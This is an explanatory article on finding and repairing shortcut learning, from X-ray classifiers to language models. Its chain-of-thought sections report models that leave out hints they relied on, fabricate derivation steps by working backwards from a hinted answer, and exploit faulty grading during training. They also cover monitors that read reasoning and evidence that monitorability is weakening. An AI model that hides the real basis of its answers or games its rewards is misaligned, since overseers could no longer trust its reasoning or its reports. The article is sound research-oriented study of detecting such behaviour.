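The most direct use of explanations is to put them into the training objective. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), Ross and colleagues penalised a model for high attributions in parts of the input that experts had marked as irrelevant:

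training loss = ordinary loss + penalty strength × attribution outside the relevant region

For the X-rays, a doctor would outline the lungs, and training would discourage any attribution to the corner with the tag. This method requires someone to mark the relevant region, and it can't help with a cue inside that region.

Another repair works on the network's activations. As with TCAV, the developer compares the activations of images with and without the cue to find a direction that represents it. All the images should come from one class, or the direction will mix the tag with the illness that usually accompanies it. The repaired network then moves every image along that direction until it matches the average image without the cue:

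new activation = activation − (distance from the cue-free average along the cue's direction) × direction

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, 3 for signs of disease and 5 for the tag, and the average untagged image has 3 and 1. The repair replaces the activation's component along the tag's direction with that of the average untagged image. If the direction points exactly along the second number, the result is 3 and 1, which removes the tag and keeps the disease signal. If the developer has misjudged the direction as (0.6, 0.8), the result is 1.08 and 2.44, which loses most of the disease signal and keeps a good part of the tag. A gentler variant leaves the activations alone and trains the network further, with a penalty if its output changes when an activation moves along the tag's direction.

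Last-layer retraining assumes that the network already detects the right features but gives the shortcut too much weight. The developer retrains only the final layer, using a balanced set with equal numbers of examples from each group. The hospital's 1,000 X-rays contain only 50 healthy patients with a tag and 50 sick patients without one, so a balanced set would have 50 images from each of the four groups. The tag does not help predict sickness in those 200 images, but the lungs are as informative as before. The smallest group limits the size of the balanced set, which can leave very little to train on. A related method, Group DRO, uses all the images but gives more weight to the groups on which the model currently performs worst.

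*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer et al., 2025) enlarges the small groups instead. An image generator alters each training picture until the model changes its answer. A teacher, who may be a human expert, then checks the result. If the generator erased the tag from a sick patient's X-ray and the model now answers "healthy", the teacher will see that the lungs are still diseased. The altered picture is added to the training data with its original label, "sick", as one more example of a sick patient without a tag. Nobody has to know about the tag beforehand, and the method can work even when the original data contain no such patients. But it depends on a generator that makes realistic changes and a teacher who can judge them.

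Developers can also edit a network's weights directly. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) take an image with the unwanted cue and a clean copy, and adjust one layer so that the image with the cue produces the same activations as the clean copy. They choose the layer with a version of Integrated Gradients that runs from the image with the cue to the clean copy. They report that a single cleaned image can be enough to correct the model.

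### Repairing the text models

UNMASK's rules can sort training examples into groups, so a developer doesn't have to label them by hand. On the toxic comments, retraining BERT's last layer on these groups raised its accuracy on the group it classified least accurately from 59.0% to 71.8%, and RoBERTa's rose from 55.7% to 72.1%. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups.

The same repair failed on the sentence pairs, but a method called product of experts worked better. It trains the network alongside a small model whose only input is which cues are present, and combines the two models' predictions. The network then gains little from learning what the small model can already predict. The most successful version also gave extra weight to unusual combinations of cue and label.

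The team tested the repaired models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed so that shared words often point to the wrong answer. BERT's accuracy rose from 52.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, to 65.0%. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by no more than 1.2 points. RoBERTa's accuracy on HANS started at 74.5% and rose by 4.1 points.

BERT was still far from repaired. HANS contains three kinds of pair in which the shared words are misleading. BERT's accuracy on these pairs was between 1% and 10% before the repair and between 19% and 55% after it, depending on the kind.

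Repairing a model to ignore cues it doesn't use has little benefit and can reduce its accuracy. When the researchers applied several repair methods to film-review cues that the edits had not shown BERT to use, most left its accuracy almost unchanged at about 92%. A method that erases the cues' directions from the activations lowered it to 72.2%, presumably because those directions carried information about the opinions that the model needed to detect.

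### A comparison on images

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five repairs when images are scarce and the shortcut is strong. They used five image tasks, each with one known shortcut:

- Squares: judge the brightness of a small square. The brightness of the background is the shortcut.
- Smiling: recognise smiling faces. The shortcut is how opaque a watermark is.
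- Blond: recognise blond hair, with the person's gender as the shortcut.
- Camelyon17: find breast cancer in tissue samples. Two hospitals' images differ in colour.
- Follicles: judge the maturity of ovarian follicles, with their size as the shortcut.

For the first four, they made two versions, each with 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched the correct label in 98% of the images in each class. In the asymmetric version, it matched in 98% of one class and 50% of the other. Each rare group, such as blond men, had eight training images and two validation images. Follicles kept its natural mix of 1,507 images.

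On symmetric Squares, the unrepaired network scored 97.5% on the validation images. On test images with all four groups in equal numbers it scored 51.1%, hardly better than guessing. The table gives the average of the four groups' accuracies on test images, using the true group labels for every repair that needs them:

| Task | No repair | Counterfactual examples | Direction penalised | Direction suppressed | Group DRO | Last layer retrained |
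|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

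Adding counterfactual examples gave the highest average on six of the nine datasets. It was also the only repair that helped much with gender, the most complicated shortcut. However, both researchers had helped to develop this method, and they used a network trained on balanced data as the teacher. A hospital developer would instead need an expert to judge thousands of altered images.

The method also failed on asymmetric Camelyon17, where average accuracy didn't change and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender looked at the altered tissue images but couldn't tell what had gone wrong, because judging the images takes expertise in pathology.

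Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it had to reuse the training images, whereas its developers recommend using images the network hasn't seen. For most tasks it had 32 images, and the network usually classified them all correctly already, which left almost no error to learn from. On Follicles, with 93 images per group, it came second. It is probably the method to try first for anyone who can set aside a few hundred balanced images, since it is quick and has few settings to choose.

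### When nobody knows the groups

Four of the five repairs require labels showing which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain these labels by clustering heatmaps with SpRAy, but got nothing usable for four of the nine datasets. The four included both versions of Blond, where the clusters often followed background colour instead of gender. In one version of Camelyon17, the clusters separated out images with a black bar across them but did not capture the colour difference between the hospitals.

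Even the usable labels were often wrong for the rare groups, which matter most. On symmetric Smiling, the clustering put 30 unsmiling faces in the group with an opaque watermark, and only 20% of them belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers usually drew the clusters by hand on a plot of the heatmaps. They knew which cue to look for and doubt that someone who didn't could have done the same.

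Wrong labels can make a repair harmful. On Follicles, penalising the cue's direction raised the average from 72.5% to 79.8% with the true labels, but lowered it to 68.8% with labels from clustering. UNMASK avoids this problem for text because its rules label every example exactly, but a short line of code can't recognise a hospital's staining colours or a person's gender in a photograph.

### Choosing a model with two validation images

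Most repairs have settings, such as the layer to work on or the strength of a penalty. Developers try many combinations and keep the model that does best on the validation images. If a rare group has only two validation images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image changes the average accuracy over four groups by 12.5 points.

Suppose the validation set has only two images from a rare group, and every repaired version of the model classifies 30% of that group correctly. Each version then has a 9% chance of getting both images right. If the developer tries 20 versions whose results are independent, there is an 85% chance that at least one gets a perfect score for the group. The developer would then choose that version even though it is no better on the group than the others.

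In Delzer and Bender's experiments on asymmetric Blond, suppressing the cue's direction in the first layer gave the best validation results, but suppressing it in the sixth gave the best test results. On Follicles, the version they selected scored 76.6% on the test images, while one that differed only in how they calculated the direction would have scored 81.1%. When the group labels came from clustering, choosing a penalised model for Follicles by its validation score worked about as well as choosing one at random.

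The simpler repairs were affected less because they had fewer settings to try. A developer who cannot get more images of the rare groups may therefore do better with a simple repair than with a powerful one that needs a long search over settings.

### Better heatmaps without better evidence

A developer might hope to check the repair by looking at new heatmaps. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, show why this isn't enough. They trained networks to tell three types of brain tumour apart on 3,064 scans from 233 patients. One version had an extra training objective, which rewarded Grad-CAM heatmaps for moving with the image when software flipped or cropped it. Training didn't use the tumours' outlines, but radiologists had drawn them, so the team could compare them with the heatmaps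 afterwards:

| Measure | Ordinary training | With the heatmap objective |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Heatmaps whose brightest point is in the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of heatmap importance inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region-removal score (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

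The heatmaps moved towards the tumours, which a doctor would find reassuring, but the results are best read as showing no clear change in faithfulness. Scores improved on one of the three faithfulness tests, got worse on another and stayed the same on the third, and these differences are small compared with the variation between groups of patients. The study covers one dataset and one type of network with a single random seed, and its training objective was not the penalty that Ross and colleagues used.

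Earlier researchers had found that a model can predict the type of tumour in this dataset's scans from parts of the image outside the tumour. For pituitary tumours, both networks were right more than 94% of the time, but the brightest point of the heatmap was in the tumour in fewer than 13% of scans. The networks may have relied on a shortcut, and neither their accuracy nor the improved heatmaps can rule that out.

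Penalising attributions directly makes the heatmap an even weaker check, because training has optimised it. Gradients shrink when a model's confidence is very high, so a network could satisfy a gradient penalty by becoming more confident and still change its diagnosis when someone removes the whole tag. In Viviano and colleagues' X-ray experiments, the model with the best heatmaps did no better than guessing, which is another reason to test the repaired model itself.

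### What a retest must contain

The retest should use images that were not used to train, repair or choose the model, and it should report accuracy separately for every combination of label and cue. For the hospital tag, the four groups are sick and healthy patients with and without a tag. A reasonable minimum is 100 images per group, because if the true accuracy is 80%, the measured accuracy will usually be within about 8 points of it.

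The separate figures matter because a repair can replace one kind of error with another. One of Ravuru and Srivastava's tests on toxic comments compared product of experts using UNMASK's cues with the same method using a list of single words. UNMASK's version wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments for each of the eight identities mentioned, but it missed more of the abusive ones, and an average would have hidden much of this difference.

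The developer should also take images that the repair didn't use, repeat the edits that confirmed the shortcut, and make control edits of the same size elsewhere in those images. Editing the tag should now change the output no more than the control edits do. Ravuru and Srivastava kept their edited sentences out of training to allow this kind of test.

A model can become less sensitive to a cue without getting better at the task, so the developer needs the results of both tests, preferably from several training runs. Retraining BERT's last layer reduced its average response to the cue-removing edits by 62%, though the paper doesn't name the task behind that figure. On the sentence pairs, the same kind of repair lowered accuracy in the worst group from 62% to 38%.

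Calibration also needs to be measured again after retraining on balanced groups, because the patient mix in the retraining data differs from the mix in use. Images from another hospital are valuable for the reasons given in the first section.

Finally, the developer should look for other shortcuts, since a model that can no longer use one cue may learn the next easiest one. The black bar in the Camelyon17 images appeared only on healthy tissue. After removing the model's reliance on colour, a developer could paste the bar onto images of cancer and see whether the answer changes to "healthy".

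## Written reasoning as an explanation of a language model

Unlike image classifiers, language models can describe their reasoning in words. Many write out steps before they answer, known as a chain of thought. If a model that diagnoses patients from written X-ray reports cited the hospital's name in its chain of thought as a reason to suspect pneumonia, an auditor could find this likely shortcut by reading.

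A chain of thought also has a better claim than a heatmap to be an explanation, because the written steps can affect the answer. A language model computes each new word from the question and everything it has written so far. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right-angled triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A model asked for the perimeter typically writes that the squares of the legs add up to 169, that the third side is therefore 13 cm, and that the total is 30 cm. If the model uses the 13 it has written to calculate the total, the text is part of the calculation.

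But a model also does a lot of computation inside its layers for every word, and none of that appears in the text. In another example from Barez and colleagues, a model writes that the third side of a triangle is 16 cm, but then uses 13 cm when it adds up the sides. Following the written steps would give a total of 33 cm, so the model must have got the 13 from somewhere else.

### The hint test

Researchers can check whether a chain of thought leaves out something important by planting a cue. They ask a question once as it stands and once with a hint, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. If the answer changes to B, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. The result is a disclosure rate:

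disclosure rate = answers that switched to the hinted option with reasoning that mentions the hint / all answers that switched to the hinted option

Suppose 40 out of 100 answers change to B when the hint is added, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 40. The disclosure rate is 25%. A language model's output is partly random, so a few answers might have changed anyway. If asking again without the hint changes 4 answers to B, the hint accounts for only about 36 of the changes, and the rate is closer to 28%.

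Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023. They rearranged the options in their prompts so that the correct one always had the same letter. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their chains of thought never mentioned the pattern and instead contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

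Both models are now obsolete. In 2025, Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test newer models trained to reason at length. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged an injected answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, says that the models in the same study disclosed the hint in well under 20% of cases. The two accounts may average over the hints differently, but in both, the models usually didn't mention the hint. Šekrst adds that training the models with rewards for their results improved faithfulness at first, but the gains soon levelled off.

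A reader may be unable to notice the omission. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) shows two responses from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to the same multiple-choice maths problem. Without a hint, the model wrongly answered E. With a hint towards the correct answer, B, it wrote a coherent derivation of B that never mentioned the hint.

Some researchers think the test makes models look worse than they are. Zaman and Srivastava, whom both papers cite, found that a hint can influence the answer through the written steps even when those steps don't mention it. The model may therefore use the steps it writes and leave out only its reason for taking them. This is a fair defence of the steps, but someone looking for shortcuts still needs the missing reason.

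Reading many responses helps if the model sometimes discloses the cue. At a disclosure rate of 25%, an auditor who reads ten responses that relied on a hint has a 94% chance of seeing it mentioned at least once, if the mentions are independent. The disclosure rate was zero for the letter pattern in the 2023 experiment, so reading more responses would not have helped.

### How a model added 36 and 59

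Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its own arithmetic with its internal computation. They used attribution graphs, which trace how features inside a network affect one another and the output. When the model added 36 and 59, some features worked like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, while others calculated more exactly. The only number in the nineties that ends in 5 is 95, so a rough estimate and an exact last digit are enough to find the sum without carrying.

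When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the digits column by column and carrying the one, as taught in school. It didn't mention anything like a lookup table.

The model gave this description only when asked about an answer, so the case is less relevant to chains of thought, although it is often cited against them. The model could have been wrong about its own arithmetic and still have used the steps it wrote before answering a different question. In a more relevant case from the same research, the researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which led to 4. The attribution graph showed that it had chosen 0.8 by working backwards from the hint. The false step was in the chain of thought itself and looked like an ordinary calculation.

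### Which steps matter

Even if a chain of thought contains no false steps, an auditor will want to know which ones affected the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by making models start again from different points in their reasoning. They cut the text off at each step, had the model complete it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer:

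importance of a step = share of completions that reach the original answer when the text includes the step − share that reach it when the text stops just before the step

In one geometry problem, a model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark did not change the share. The second led the model to use a wrong sign in the position of a point, and raised the share from about 52% to about 94%. A reader could not have told from the wording that only one of the remarks mattered.

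Measurements from 50 completions are rough. Even if the true share is 50% both before and after a step, the two measured shares will differ by 10 points or more about a third of the time. The team therefore looked for lasting shifts across neighbouring steps, and counted a step as important only if it was at least 95% likely to have moved the share by more than 10 points.

They then asked other language models to pick out the important steps by reading the text. Capable models did better than a simple baseline that used how common important steps are, but they fell well short of the best score possible with such noisy measurements. A model trained specifically for this task came close to that limit on responses with wrong answers but remained far below it on responses with right answers.

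The measure can miss steps that the answer depends on. In the triangle example, the perimeter depends on the step that gives the third side as 13 cm, but that step would score about zero because almost every completion that started just before it would work out the same number.

When Du and colleagues switched on the extended reasoning mode of their smallest model, the proportion of responses that were likely to succeed from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. They infer that the model had effectively solved these problems before the response began. But the model wrote out new reasoning in each completion, so the result shows only that it reliably reasoned its way to the right answer, not that it could have done so without writing anything.

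### Tampering with easy and hard questions

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered the steps instead. They took questions that the open model Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. They might change a 2 to a 7, for example, or insert a sentence ruling out the correct option. If the model used the altered step, it should go on to give a wrong answer:

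| Questions | Model's usual accuracy | Altered step led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BBH) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The model followed the altered text more often on the kinds of questions it found harder. The same pattern appeared within the general-knowledge questions, where the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for the global facts category. It also appeared in a Llama model. A DeepSeek model trained for reasoning followed altered steps less often, and its rate depended less on difficulty.

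Jia and Mu attribute almost all of this variation to difficulty and very little to the kind of alteration, but some of their figures suggest that the kind of alteration matters too. On multi-step arithmetic problems from the hard set, changing a number led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, while inserting misleading sentences did so less than 25% of the time.

Another possible explanation is that the right answers to hard questions were fragile. A model that is right only 58% of the time probably gets some answers by luck, and any disturbance might change those. However, the wrong answers tended to reuse words from the altered step, which suggests that the model was following it. On easy questions, recovering from an altered step doesn't prove that the original step was useless, since the model could have worked out the number again from the question. The experiment therefore gives good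 evidence that written steps influence answers to hard questions, and weaker evidence that they don't influence answers to easy ones.

### Spotting unfaithful reasoning by reading it

Unfaithful reasoning is more common when the answer is wrong. Angdembay and colleagues analysed 1,303 chains of thought from four models, using human labels of whether each one was faithful. Of the 514 that ended in a wrong answer, 45% were unfaithful, compared with 14% of the 789 that ended in a correct one.

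Reading the text is also a less reliable way to detect unfaithful reasoning when the answer is wrong. The team gave GPT-4o-mini each question and chain of thought, without the correct answer, and asked it to rate how unfaithful the reasoning was. Its AUC was 0.830 for right answers and 0.679 for wrong ones. Predicting unfaithfulness only from whether the answer was wrong would have given an AUC of 0.703 on the whole collection, not far below GPT-4o-mini's 0.782. The annotators' labels may also be wrong, because people can't see a model's computation either. A high AUC may partly reflect GPT-4o-mini and the annotators finding the same texts suspicious.

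Information from inside the model helps detect whether its written reasoning is faithful. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on activations recorded while a model wrote its reasoning. For the open model Qwen3, the classifier's balanced accuracy averaged 0.749 over five datasets, compared with 0.575 for a language model that read only the text and 0.5 for guessing. Some of the classifier's advantage over the language model may come from its training on labelled examples.

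### Committing to an answer early

A model that relies on a hint may settle on its answer before it has written much reasoning. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, used this to look for shortcuts. After each step, they measured how widely the model's probabilities were spread over possible answers, using entropy:

entropy = −(sum over possible answers of probability × log₂ of that probability)

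The entropy is 2 bits if four answers are equally likely, but only about 0.24 bits if one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. Low entropy therefore means that the model's answer is nearly settled, and the researchers treated it as a sign of a shortcut when it appeared early in the reasoning.

They created three kinds of shortcut for maths and programming questions:

- **Stated hint:** the prompt included a remark that a Stanford professor thought a certain answer was right.
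- **Hidden hint:** the right answer appeared in the prompt without comment, for example as the number of a maths question, and the model learned during training to use it.
- **Faulty grading:** the training program also rewarded wrong answers with a certain feature, such as any maths answer divisible by 5.

A response counted as a shortcut if its answer passed with the hint or faulty grading in place but failed without it. For comparison, GPT-4o read the chains of thought and tried to identify the shortcuts. The table gives F1 scores for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that really were shortcuts with the share of shortcuts that were flagged, and 1 is perfect:

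| Shortcut | Maths, reading the text | Maths, early commitment | Code, reading the text | Code, early commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated hint | 0.641 | 0.732 | 0.627 | 0.633 |
| Hidden hint | 0.622 | 0.904 | 0.384 | 0.748 |
| Faulty grading | 0.602 | 0.906 | 0.522 | 0.796 |

Early commitment to an answer was a much better sign of shortcut use than the written reasoning when the model had learned the shortcut in training, but it was hardly better for hints stated in programming questions. GPT-4o, which read the reasoning, dates from 2024, so a current model might narrow the gap by reading more carefully. An earlier method that samples several answers after each step did about as well on maths but took roughly ten times as long. The useful discovery therefore seems to be the early commitment itself rather than this way of measuring it.

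Early commitment to an answer can also be harmless. A model asked for the capital of France should settle on its answer from the first word. Zhang and colleagues used difficult maths questions, where early commitment is more suspicious, and an auditor would need to do the same. The measure also requires access to the model's probabilities.

An auditor who already suspects a particular hint can test for its influence more directly by removing the hint and asking the model again. Early commitment is more useful when nobody knows what the shortcut might be. Auditors can use it to pick out suspicious responses, but they still have to work out what those responses have in common.

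### Whether the text counts as an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer. To be faithful, each step must affect the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, and the text must include every critical cause. The logic should also be sound, but this condition is less strict because a model can reason badly and report its reasoning accurately. A chain of thought that leaves out a decisive hint fails the third condition, even if its steps are sensible.

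They also estimate that 217 of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought relied on the text accurately describing the model's reasoning, as did 14 of 35 medical papers. These numbers are approximate because GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts, but they suggest that the assumption is common in medicine, where mistakes could hurt patients.

Other researchers emphasise what the written reasoning does reveal. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats reading it as an imperfect but promising safety measure, and warns that changes in training could make it less reliable. In the OpenAI study *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are generally more informative about a model's behaviour. Emmons and colleagues (2025), cited by Du and colleagues, found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve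 the task.

This last point is a good objection to the hint test, because a hint gives the answer away and the model can use it without writing anything. Leaving out the hint is therefore weak evidence that the model would leave out a necessary step in a long calculation. The tampering experiment supports this, since altering steps mattered most on hard questions.

The two sides disagree less than the title *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* suggests. Neither claims that a chain of thought is always faithful or that it is worthless. Barez and colleagues recommend that people keep using chains of thought to communicate with models and monitor them, as long as they check the text before relying on it as an explanation.

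For finding shortcuts, though, the sceptics have the stronger case. Shortcuts are easy cues, so a model that associates a hospital's name with pneumonia can use that association without writing any steps, just as it can use a hint. If models are most faithful about the steps they need to write, their chains of thought should be a better guide to errors in long calculations than to shortcuts. An auditor who sees a suspicious cue in the text has good reason to test it by editing the input, but not seeing one is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use a shortcut.

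### Models that need to write less

Models also need written reasoning for fewer tasks than before. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, based on its tests of models before their release. In the full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people oversee these systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

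One of AISI's tests measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing out any working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* separately arrived at a similar figure using a broader set of tasks. It estimated that, without written reasoning, the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take people probably 15 to 40 minutes. The true figure could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour because the model solved nearly everything in the test. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

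The cause seems to be general progress. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that models whose initial training makes them better at predicting text also reason better without written steps. Some changes to the network's design have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), a post by the LessWrong user draganover, gathers more evidence of the link with text prediction. Since developers are always trying to improve text prediction, the trend will probably continue.

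These measurements show what models can do without written reasoning, but a model may still use the steps it writes even when it could solve the problem without them. The OpenAI team calls its measures imperfect proxies for how much people can learn from the text. Still, most questions people ask a language model take much less than 40 minutes to answer, so the argument that models are faithful when they need to write covers fewer everyday uses than it did a year ago.

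Training may reverse some of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. This stage improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, and in other models it made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. But text can be informative about an answer without revealing its cause. A derivation of B that never mentions the hint still lets a reader predict the answer B perfectly, so this reward alone might not teach a model to disclose the hint.

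## Explanations read from a language model's activations

When a model uses a cue without mentioning it in its chain of thought, information about the cue must still pass through the model's activations. Each activation is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that nobody can read directly. To interpret an activation, researchers either split it into features and label them, or train a second language model to describe it in sentences.

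### Features that people can label

A single number in an activation rarely has one clear meaning, because a network spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions that are easier to interpret. It rewrites the activation as a sum:

activation = (strength of feature 1 × direction of feature 1) + (strength of feature 2 × direction of feature 2) + … + constant + error

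Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the features' strengths, so only a few features are active at once. The list of possible features is long. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used 64 for every number in the activation.

Suppose a model is reading an X-ray report and one layer's activation is (5, 4). The autoencoder might split this into 5 × (0.6, 0.8) for the hospital's name and 2 × (1, 0) for signs of lung disease. The first number in the activation is then the sum of 3 from the hospital feature and 2 from the disease feature. Setting the hospital feature's strength to zero leaves (2, 0), which is the disease signal alone.

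A person has to label each of the autoencoder's features by looking at the passages where it is strongest and at the words that become more or less likely when it is removed. Some of the activation can't be labeled because it ends up in the error term, which held 1–15% of the variation in the model that Marks and colleagues studied.

### Removing gender from a job classifier

Marks and colleagues used these features to repair a classifier that predicted from a short biography whether a person was a professor or a nurse. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. Last-layer retraining and Group DRO need at least a few examples that break such a pattern, and this data had none.

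Their method, SHIFT, has three steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's accuracy, using a version of Integrated Gradients, and keep the most important ones. This left 67 features.
2. Read the passages that activate each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women.
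3. Set the irrelevant features to zero and, if accuracy suffers, train the classifier further on the same biased data.

They tested the results on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. A classifier that ignores gender should give the answer that matches the person's gender about half the time:

| Classifier | Right about profession | Answer matches gender | Accuracy in worst group |
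|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Irrelevant features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then trained further | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The repaired classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data. The team couldn't do the same with individual neurons, because hardly any were interpretable.

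A later post on the Alignment Forum, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, argues that this task was too easy. A new classifier, trained on the biographies with pronouns and gendered titles deleted, was right 93.7% of the time, and 89.2% of the time in its worst group, without a sparse autoencoder. However, that classifier used an early layer of the language model. On the layer that Marks and colleagues had used, deleting the words gave only 86.5%. The post also reports that most of the effect of removing the 55 features came from the 10 closest to individual words. Removing just those 10 gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, compared with 58.5% for removing the other 45.

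Deleting words works only if someone already knows that gender is the problem, whereas a person reading 67 features might discover it. But Marks and colleagues built the gender cue into the data themselves, so their experiment doesn't show how often an unsuspecting reader would notice it.

Later tests have mostly measured how well the method handles a known cue, not whether anyone would spot it. *SAEBench* (2025) turns SHIFT into an automatic benchmark on biographies and Amazon reviews, replacing the human judge with a classifier trained to recognise the cue. It measures whether a sparse autoencoder separates the cue from the proper features. Shan and Mueller found in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* that removing selected features from the larger Gemma-2-9B reduced its race and gender stereotypes about professions without making it worse at recognising names. The method therefore looks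 useful beyond the original small model when someone has already identified the cue.

### Turning activations into sentences

A sparse autoencoder can describe an activation only with the features on its list. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses ordinary English instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

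- **The verbaliser** receives an activation in the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
- **The reconstructor** receives only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. It is cut off after the layer that the activation came from.

Both copies learn from the same quantity:

reconstruction error = average of (distance between the original activation and the reconstructed one)²

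The reconstructor is trained by regression and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that leads to a closer reconstruction. Training doesn't require the correct description of an activation, which nobody knows.

The team reports the result as the share of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

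If always guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the NLA's error is 3, the NLA explains 0.7 of the variance. The three NLAs reached between 0.6 and 0.8, so a few paragraphs of English captured most of the variance in the activations.

This objective does not require the text to be readable or true. In early experiments, the text in some runs became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5 of what a language model might be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. This training alone explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. During reinforcement learning, they also penalised the verbaliser for writing too differently from before.

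### Why an English prompt got a Russian answer

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or other languages. One prompt still got a Russian answer after Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the word "vodka", which seemed an obvious cue, with "champagne". In the original prompt, the NLA's explanations referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared, and they described the user as someone whose first language was really Russian.

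They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. For each conversation, they counted how often the explanations mentioned the language the model switched to and how often other foreign languages. Mentions of the language it switched to appeared well before the model wrote anything in it, while mentions of the others stayed near zero. The NLA was therefore not just mentioning foreign languages at random.

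The researchers suspected a fault in the training data because these references were so persistent and often came before any plausible cue. If someone had translated a Russian user's prompt into English but left the reply in Russian, the model would be rewarded for working out the user's original language from English text. The researchers later found training examples with this fault.

The model had learned a shortcut from the faulty examples and used faint signs of a user's first language to choose the language of its reply. The best evidence for this account is that the researchers described the fault in the data before they found it. Retraining the model without those examples would be a stronger test. A simple search for replies in a different language from their prompts could also have found the fault, but the explanations gave the researchers a reason to look for it.

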